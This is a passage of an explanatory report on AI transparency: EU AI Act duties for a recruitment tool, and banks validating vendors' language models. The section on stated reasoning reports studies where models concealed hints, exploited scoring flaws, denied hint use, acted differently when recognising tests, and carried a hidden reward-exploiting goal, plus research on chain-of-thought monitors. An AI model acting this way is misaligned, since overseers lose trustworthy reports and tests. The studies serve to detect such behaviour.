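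The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its main transparency duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, so they do not apply yet.

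The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer". In the Act, "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors. A rule or exemption for "operators" can therefore apply to both a software company and the municipality that buys its product.

### From the developer's files to a rejected candidate

The recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues assessed for a municipality interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer and ranks the candidates. Before selling such a tool, its developer will have to write technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and signed and dated test reports. A cautious municipality would find answers to most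 of its questions in this documentation.

However, the municipality has no right to see the documentation. Under *Article 11* (European Commission), developers write it for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that involve notified bodies. The recruitment tool's developer therefore assesses its own compliance. Unless an authority requests the documentation, perhaps nobody outside the company will read it.

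The municipality gets the instructions for use instead. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these to state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight. Several entries that a recruiter would particularly want are conditional. The developer must give results for particular groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate", and must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable".

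The American model cards for hospital software were stricter in this respect, because developers had to respond under all 31 headings, even if only to say they had no information. If the instructions for the recruitment tool do not mention candidates who write in a second language, the municipality cannot tell whether the developer never tested the tool on them or tested it and considered the result inappropriate to include.

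The municipality's assessment had revealed that outsourced human scorers, not the model, judged a minority of candidates. Article 13 does not list this kind of fact. A careful developer would include it as information that operators need to interpret the scores, but one who saw the instructions as a description of software might leave it out. Brännström and colleagues observe that one organisation often writes documentation from its own perspective, and another organisation with a different perspective has to read it.

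Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the municipality to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the municipality may control very few of them. It could also delete its logs after six months, so a candidate who complains in the eighth month could not use them.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override outputs, and interrupt the system. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, also requires developers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is modest, given that even physicians trained in AI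 literacy followed a language model's mistakes in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The municipality must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the tool and tell candidates that it is using AI. If the tool may present a serious risk, the municipality must suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities. As a public body, it may not use the tool unless the developer has registered it in an EU database.

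Public authorities must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, notes that organisations that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices must do the same. A supermarket that used the same recruitment tool would not need to make this assessment. The municipality must base its assessment partly on the developer's instructions, so anything missing from them may be missing from the assessment too. The 2026 amendment lets operators refer to an existing data protection assessment rather than repeat work.

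Finally, a rejected candidate can ask the municipality for an explanation. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the right does not cover safety systems in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

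| Information | Who supplies it | Who receives it | Who has no right to it under these articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (11) | Developer | Authorities on request; notified bodies for some systems | Municipality, candidate |
| Logs (12, 26) | The system, automatically | Whoever controls them | Candidate |
| Instructions for use (13) | Developer | Municipality | Candidate |
| Means of oversight (14) | Developer | The municipality's overseers | Candidate |
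| Notice that AI is in use (26) | Municipality | Candidate | – |
| Assessment of effects on rights (27) | Municipality | Authority | Developer, candidate |
| Explanation of a decision (86) | Municipality | Candidate who asks | – |

The candidate has to rely on the municipality, which has to rely on the developer. If the developer does not tell the municipality about the human scorers, the municipality cannot tell the candidate.

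An operator can get more information by changing the system. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that an operator may itself legally become the "provider", for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The original developer must then give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limits and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The operator would also take on all the duties of a developer.

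Developers also depend on their suppliers. If the recruitment tool uses another company's language model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking either of these rules.

Operators may not realise how much the Act requires of them. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps operators prepare for the Act says that many treat the evidence required by Article 26 as "the vendor's job". That is one practitioner's impression, but British financial firms similarly rely on vendors' assurances about the systems they buy.

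### Whether the Act requires explainable models

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for operators to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act does not specify a method or a threshold for sufficient transparency. Lawyers and engineers can read the requirement in two ways, which would lead developers to build quite different products.

On the stricter reading, the model has to be explainable. A recruiter who sees only "61 out of 100" has little idea how to interpret it. Article 13 and Annex IV both refer to technical measures that help operators interpret outputs, and Article 86 requires the municipality to give the main elements of its decision. Post-hoc explanations might not be enough. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) summarises a legal analysis by Fresz and colleagues, who found that current explanation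 methods often fail to meet legal expectations, particularly for faithfulness and confidence estimates. A developer who accepted this reading would probably choose an inherently interpretable model.

On the more permissive reading, operators must be able to interpret the output but not the model. A parent can interpret a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, because someone has tested it and explained that 39°C means a fever. The instructions for the recruitment tool could state how often its scores matched those of trained recruiters, and for which candidates they matched less often. Dhaini and colleagues also describe a case study by Panigutti and colleagues of software for supervising exams. The study illustrated how a developer could provide transparency and human oversight even though the software's decisions were not inherently interpretable.

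The wording of Article 13 fits the permissive reading better. It requires a description of explanatory features only "where applicable", a limit that would be unnecessary if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. Annex IV also requires developers to record the trade-offs they made in choosing technical solutions, which implies that they have a choice. Even under the permissive reading, a developer cannot supply a score without guidance, so somebody has to test what the score means and tell the operator.

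Article 86 is harder to satisfy with tests and documentation alone. The municipality could tell a rejected candidate that she came 14th, that it invited the top ten to an interview, and that her answer about teamwork scored poorly. These facts might count as the main elements of the decision. But she would not know why the answer scored poorly, and the municipality could not tell her if the tool cannot provide a reason.

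BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful if it answers the questions a person's rights entitle them to ask. Either standard would probably require more than a rank and a low mark. But neither is binding, and courts have not yet settled what Article 86 requires.

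The right in Article 86 may also matter less than its wording suggests. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the equivalent right in the GDPR is likely to overshadow it, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR right, which the Court of Justice interpreted in the Austrian credit case, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Article 86 therefore adds most when a recruiter makes the decision after looking at the ranking, which is how many employers would use the tool.

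### Eight interviews about explainability

Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people between December 2024 and January 2025 to study how practitioners understood these requirements, and eight agreed to an interview. All eight worked in Europe and had at least five years' experience in law, policy or AI development. They included a legal researcher, a data engineer, two consultants, two research scientists, the head of an AI training company and an account executive at a software firm. Two researchers attended each online interview, and the team grouped the answers into themes.

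The interviewees agreed that explainability had no established definition and that different people need different explanations. One said that tools like SHAP were too technical for most end-users. Several complained that the Act did not specify what counts as transparent, and some said that few organisations had the skills to use explanation tools properly. Two believed that making a model more interpretable greatly reduces its accuracy, although Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off in their comparisons on tabular data.

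The interviewees warned that companies might respond to a vague rule with "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". A developer could add a coloured bar chart to the recruitment tool and describe it in the instructions as an aid to interpretation. Without a standard for faithfulness, an inspector would struggle to object. To prevent this, the interviewees wanted clearer standards, rules for individual sectors, and explanations designed for the people who use them.

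The study interviewed eight people, too few to represent the companies that the Act covers, and did not seek out recruiters or job applicants. The interview guide also described Article 13 as ensuring that outputs are "explainable to relevant stakeholders". That wording is close to the strict reading, whereas the article itself refers to interpreting and using outputs. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners find the rules unclear, but they do not reliably show which reading participants would have chosen without that description.

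Dhaini and colleagues conclude that limited expertise delays companies in adopting explanation tools. They do not report how long any company waited or whether any postponed an AI system as a result.

### The European standards

The EU intends technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Developers may use other methods, but must describe in their technical documentation how those methods meet the Act's requirements.

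In *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, described how far the work had progressed by 10 July 2026.

| Subject of the standard | Status on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by national members; publication expected in the summer |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished; drafters working through comments |
| Taxonomy | In consultation until 16 July |
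| Risk management | In consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | In consultation until 30 July |
| Trust framework, part 1: logging | In consultation until 20 August |
| Bias | Sent to the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | Sent to the Commission; consultation expected in September |

The standard closest to completion covers how a company organises its work. The two at the bottom of the table may matter more to a municipality worried about unfair scores, but in July they had not yet reached public consultation. Explaining individual outputs is not the stated subject of any of the eight standards.

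Finished standards may still leave developers with choices. A general standard has to suit systems for recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading, so it can hardly prescribe one explanation method or accuracy level for all of them. It is more likely to specify a procedure, such as identifying the users, deciding what they need to know and testing whether they understand it. That would make superficial explanations harder to defend, but an authority would still have to judge whether a developer had done enough.

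### Why the EU postponed the duties

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
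| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Every member state to have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the date mainly because the standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise compliance. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than it was worth. This is reasonable, since the recruitment tool's developer might have paid for an explanation feature in 2026 and then found that the eventual standard required something else.

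The Commission had proposed to start the duties only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they would then have applied six or 12 months later. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for and keep slow drafting of standards from automatically postponing the law. But if the standard on bias is still unfinished in December 2027, developers will face the same problem as in 2026.

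The delay also disadvantages job applicants, because employers can go on using recruitment tools without the new duties to monitor them, keep their logs and tell candidates about them. Late standards are a weak reason to postpone the simplest of these duties, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell candidates that it is using AI.

A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption applies to "operators" in the Act's wide sense, so it covers the employer as well as the developer. In 2029, a private company could buy a recruitment tool first sold in 2027 and have no right under the Act to instructions for use. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

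This gives developers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid major changes. A developer that discovers its tool scores some candidates unfairly might hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would make the tool subject to all the duties.

The amendment has also left the starting date of Article 86 unclear. It postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment does not expressly change that. Yet the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A court could decide that candidates already have the right or that it has no effect until December 2027.

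If the right to an explanation already applies, a municipality may have to give a candidate one at least 16 months before the developer has to provide the information needed for it. Until then, the municipality can get that information only if its contract requires the developer to share it or the developer chooses to.

Uncertainty about what evidence is enough has therefore delayed the law, but there is much less evidence that it has delayed the use of AI. The regulation mentions costs and difficulties for companies but gives no figure for how many systems they held back. The postponement may even speed up adoption over the next year, since an employer can buy a recruitment tool now without taking on the new duties.

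### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a developer can build and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The developer and a national authority agree on a plan, which may include trials in real conditions. Financial regulators have run similar programmes since 2016. The European Commission's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for some systems, with priority for smaller companies.

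The recruitment tool's developer could show the authority a draft of the instructions, the test results, and a sample explanation for a rejected candidate. The authority might reply that the results need to be broken down by first language, or that the explanation does not show which answers mattered. The developer could fix both problems before the first sale. Several experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted sandboxes for this purpose.

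In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write that developers understand their systems but struggle to work out which tests would satisfy a legal requirement. Authorities know the law but, depending on the country, have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. Numbers alone also cannot establish whether a system is acceptable, because that depends on its use. An object detector that is 99% accurate may be good enough for a security camera but wholly unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a driverless car.

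Their proposed remedy is a software tool that links legal requirements to tests, runs the tests, and shows the results to everyone involved. They have not yet evaluated how well it works in a sandbox. Their account of what developers and authorities need comes partly from their team's work assessing AI for companies, so it may reflect the problems of companies that had already sought help.

This arrangement leaves out operators. Landa-Oregi and colleagues design for developers, authorities and technical experts, and the Act requires only the developer and the authority to agree on the plan. A recruiter who would have to use the instructions might therefore never see them during the process. The Act does allow developers to run real-world tests in partnership with operators. An authority could include such a test in the plan to check whether recruiters can interpret the scores and notice the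 wrong ones.

Sandboxes will be of limited help to the first developers because member states have until 2 August 2027 to open them, four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Many developers will have to decide what evidence to collect before any sandbox has produced an answer.

Different countries may also reach different answers. Landa-Oregi and colleagues note the European Parliament's concern that developers could choose the least strict sandbox. The Commission must adopt common rules on how sandboxes operate, but these may not settle how much evidence is enough for a particular recruitment tool.

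At the end of a developer's time in a regulatory sandbox, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use to help demonstrate compliance. Under Article 57, the report becomes public only if both agree. If they don't, other developers cannot use it to learn what evidence the authority accepted, and a municipality considering the tool will have to ask the developer for a copy.

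## Generative models in banks: checking what cannot be fully explained

Under the EU's AI Act, a municipality may buy a recruitment tool without seeing the evidence that it works. Bank supervisors ask more of buyers. American supervisors have advised banks since 2011 to validate the models they use, including those they buy, and British supervisors set out similar principles in 2023. Bank staff can validate a scorecard fairly easily, but validating a language model is much harder, especially if another company trains, runs and changes it.

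### How banks validate a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the American guidance in 2011. Bankers knew it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It divided validation into checks of a model's conceptual soundness, analysis of its outcomes and ongoing monitoring, and expected independent experts to challenge the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it in April 2026 and keeps all four elements.

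Suppose a bank builds a scorecard to predict which small businesses will miss loan payments. A validator checks its conceptual soundness by examining why the developers chose these inputs and this type of model, and which data they left out. She might object that all the records come from years of low interest rates. In the outcomes analysis, she compares the predictions with what happened. If the scorecard gave each of 1,000 businesses a 5% risk, about 50 of them should have missed payments. Monitoring repeats these comparisons after launch because customers, products and the economy change.

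Independent challenge, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", requires people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An analyst who reports to the head of lending may know what is wrong with the scorecard but lack the necessary independence and standing.

Conceptual soundness is the check that depends most on understanding the model. But SR 26-2 states that reviewing a model's theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. It also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells users about the model's limits and considers restricting its use.

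The British equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Financial Institutions News notes that the statement is technology-neutral but deliberately includes factors relevant to AI.

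### What changes with a vendor's language model

Suppose the same bank pays for access to a vendor's language model and builds an assistant that handles complaints about fees. The assistant reads a customer's letter, finds the relevant page of the bank's policy, recommends whether to refund the fee, and drafts a reply. The bank wrote the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each letter) and owns the policy documents, but the model runs on the vendor's servers.

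| Check | Scorecard built by the bank | Assistant built on a vendor's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The validator can examine the data, assumptions and formula | The validator can examine the prompt and the policy search, but not the model's weights or training data |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with missed payments | Compare recommendations with experienced staff's decisions, running each letter several times |
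| Monitoring | Look for changes in customers and the economy | Also look for changes in the model |
| Independent challenge | Experts can have the model changed | Experts can have the prompt, the documents or the permitted uses changed, but not the model |

Hidden training data also makes the outcomes analysis less reliable. If the validator tests the assistant on published ombudsman decisions, the model may do well because those decisions were in its training data. She cannot check whether they were, so she should use the bank's own unpublished letters.

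Outputs vary because a language model produces text one small piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A developer can set the software to always pick the most likely piece, but the answers may still differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an openly available model 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because a busy server groups requests in a way that slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic. Modified server software gave 1,000 identical answers, but a bank can't install it on a vendor's servers. Different wording is usually harmless, but the validator has to find out whether the refund recommendation changes too.

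The vendor may also change the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Vendors often offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, so a bank can test a new version before switching, but they eventually retire the old one. In the Bank of England's minutes of a February 2026 meeting with industry, members described having limited control over vendors' changes, which often came at short notice.

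A small monitoring sample will miss many such changes. If an update raises the share of letters the assistant gets wrong from 4% to 7%, staff who check 100 letters a month would expect to find about seven errors instead of four. But even without the update, they would find seven or more in about one month in ten, so they might reasonably ignore the increase. In a sample of 1,000 letters, a rise from about 40 errors to about 70 would be unmistakable.

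SR 26-2 recognises that vendors may withhold code, data and methods. It still describes good practice as understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design and development data. A bank could rarely gain that understanding of a leading language model, but SR 26-2 does not cover such models.

### Generative AI outside the American guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, it replaces SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine learning remains in scope. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

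The exclusion changes less than it seems to, because SR 26-2 has little force even for the models it covers. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law, whichever kind of model a bank uses, as Stanley (2026) tells bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers have to work out many of the answers themselves, particularly for agents. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. A bank could therefore be asked about its complaints assistant without having any guidance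 on what a good answer would be.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, said the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than three months later, on 22 July, two trade groups for large banks still referred to it as a planned request.

Those groups, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), addressed their letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The letter is a good guide to what large banks would tell the American agencies. It discusses foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. For these models, the groups want supervisors to put more weight on outcomes, continuous monitoring and controls on each use than on "full transparency into the inner workings".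 They report that banks already expect more explainability in lending, customer service and compliance than in low-risk productivity tools. They also want supervisors to recognise that banks have little control over AI vendors when only a few companies supply the models.

The letter links supervision to slower adoption. It quotes an earlier submission by the Bank Policy Institute, which said that some members had dealt with examiners who might not appreciate the benefits and risks of particular AI uses, and that this could make whole organisations hesitate. This resembles the delays British firms described at the Bank of England's roundtables. But the groups behind the letter represent banks that want lighter supervision, and they do not count the delayed projects.

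On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), named after the Trump administration's new term for artificial intelligence, has 16 components and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. It suggests basing controls less on a system's technical sophistication than on the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

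*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank might consider when classifying a system. The OCC framework treats the older principles of model risk management as useful but lets banks adapt them for variable outputs and for models that vendors continuously update. It creates no requirements but gives examiners a list of topics to raise. Banks still don't know how much evidence is enough.

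Britain did not exclude generative models from SS1/23. At the February meeting, members discussed how it applies to the models, prompts and document-retrieval software. Generative AI nevertheless makes up more than half of the systems that British financial firms report, so supervisors' expectations have not kept it out of British finance. However, SS1/23 covers only some of those firms, and many of the systems do low-risk work.

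### The model's stated reasoning

Many language models now write out steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a disputed fee, a model might write that the bank charged the customer twice and that bank policy allows refunds of duplicate charges. These steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even though they resemble the explanation a validator wants.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint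 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions.

In another part of the study, the researchers trained models on tasks where a scoring flaw let them earn a high score by choosing a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

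These hints were artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or longer than another, then asked again with the two swapped. A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself, so at least one of its arguments must be wrong. When a model did this consistently, with a plausible argument each time, they inferred that something other than the argument had determined the answers. The rate ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The newer reasoning models did much better, although this test detects only some kinds of unfaithfulness.

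Asking the model directly may not help either. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) repeated the hint experiment but told the models to report any unusual content in the prompt. Some responses included denials that the hints had been used, even when a comparison of results showed that the hints had changed the models' answers.

Other experiments are more favourable. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written steps are more revealing when a model cannot solve a task without them. In their tests, models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing while completing hard tasks. This is compatible with the lower rates that Chen and colleagues found on hard questions, because the hint gave away the answer and the model did not need the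 written steps. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor given a model's reasoning detected far more misbehaviour than one given only its actions and final answers.

A bank can therefore treat a model's stated reasoning as a warning sign, but only as weak proof of how the model reached its decision. If the complaints assistant's reasoning mentions a customer's nationality, somebody should investigate, but nationality may still have mattered even if the reasoning mentions only the fee and the policy. A model can often make a simple refund decision without written steps, so the steps may reveal less about that decision than about a long calculation.

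The bank may not see the original reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it withheld the full text of the reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. A customer who gets a summary has to trust that it accurately represents the reasoning, and that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The validator can test the model without access to the vendor's files by changing a detail in the letter that should not matter, such as the customer's name, and running both versions many times. If the refund rate differs, the name affects the decision, even if it does not appear in the model's stated reasoning.

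### Tracing features inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the network's internal activity directly. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers often train a second network to describe the activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme.

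*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a way to follow these features from a prompt to an answer:

1. Train the second network to reproduce the calculations in part of the original model, using features in place of neurons.
2. Run a prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and discard the small contributions.
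4. Suppress or replace a feature in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the resulting diagram predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to its answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

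They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

Developers use such methods to check their own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal features associated with the model recognising when it is being tested. When they suppressed some of these features, the model behaved badly somewhat more often. It might therefore behave slightly worse in real use than its ordinary test results suggested.

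*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what outsiders lose without access to a model's weights and training data. The researchers trained a model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all of them found the goal. The fourth team didn't find it; they could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a bank would. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the successful teams also searched the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

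A bank that rents a language model cannot trace the model's features, because the vendor's service returns only text. Steps 1 to 3 require recordings of the activity inside the network, and step 4 requires changing that activity while the model runs. The vendor could do this for the bank, but not for every decision. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. Their diagrams also captured only part of what the model did.

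A bank that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has more options. It can control when the model changes. Anthropic has also released software for tracing features in several such models, though the bank would need specialists to use it. The model's training data might still be secret.

### Records of prompts, documents and actions

For each complaint, a bank can keep its own record of the letter, the prompt, the model version, the policy pages the software retrieved, the recommendation, and any action the assistant took, such as a payment. The trade groups' letter describes similar logs of each action an agent takes, along with rules on when a person has to approve an action and a way to shut the agent down.

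Staff can use such a record to find many ordinary faults. Suppose the assistant refuses a refund that the policy allows. If the log shows that the software retrieved a 2023 page that the bank has since replaced, staff can correct the search without knowing how the language model works.

If the log shows that the software retrieved the right page, the problem is harder, because the log does not show whether the page affected the recommendation. Staff can test this by running the same letter with and without the page, several times each because outputs vary. If the assistant recommends a refund in 4 of 20 runs with the page and 5 of 20 without it, the page makes little difference, and something else that the test does not identify is producing the refusals.

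One participant at the consortium's February meeting said that language models can offer traceability, and that following a model's reasoning could help developers assess how decisions evolve. Developers can trace the sequence of events this way, but a log containing the model's stated reasoning explains the causes only as reliably as that reasoning does.

### What model makers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest model makers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (December 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them.

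The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall may be due to these changes. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happened after release, such as how people used the models and what effects this had.

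A bank validating its complaints assistant would want to know what data the model was trained on, so that it could check whether the test material was included. It would also want to know about other users' experience, since other banks might have found the model unreliable with letters in poor English.

Companies give several reasons for withholding such information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety when it omitted the model's size, training data and training method. Disclosing details of training data can also help authors and publishers sue for copyright infringement. The safety argument is stronger for withholding instructions that would help someone build a dangerous model than for withholding a list of data sources or a notice that the model has changed. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell models to businesses,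 although IBM is not among the leading developers of the most capable models. Wan and colleagues suggest that most large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

Vendors could also give banks information privately. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association have proposed that developers share a "nutrition label" for their AI agents under controlled conditions. According to *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, the documents would help a bank determine which automated system is acting, what it may do and which records exist if something goes wrong. The label resembles the model cards that ONC required in hospital software, but it would be voluntary.

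### The AI Consortium's proposals

The Bank of England and the FCA set up the AI Consortium in 2025 to discuss such problems with industry. Its members come from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities, and one of its four workshops covers explainability and transparency in generative AI. According to the Bank's minutes of a June 2026 meeting, that workshop proposed defining explainability by outcomes. A firm would aim to understand how a system reaches decisions and whether it behaves as intended, without having to explain each calculation.

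The workshop suggested that firms validate the whole system as well as its parts. For the complaints assistant, this means testing the search, the prompt and the language model separately, then testing the refund recommendations they produce together. Firms need both kinds of test because a vendor can update one part independently. For example, a new version of the model might follow instructions more literally and start recommending against refunds because of a badly worded sentence in the prompt that had practically no effect on the old version.

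Members at the workshop also said that banks often classify generative systems as high-risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to match the controls to the use. They wanted banks to be able to consider mitigating factors, with strong governance and clear limits on what a system may do. This seems reasonable for an assistant that only drafts replies for staff to check. The change would also reduce work for the firms whose employees proposed it, so a supervisor would want evidence that each mitigating factor works. For instance, if the factor is human review, the bank should measure how often reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes.

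Members called for stronger oversight of vendors, and the workshop on concentration risk has been working with an industry group on ways to make the AI supply chain more transparent. Neither set of minutes specifies what a vendor would have to disclose or what would happen if it refused. The members include employees of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which sell AI services to banks, but the minutes do not attribute opinions to anyone.

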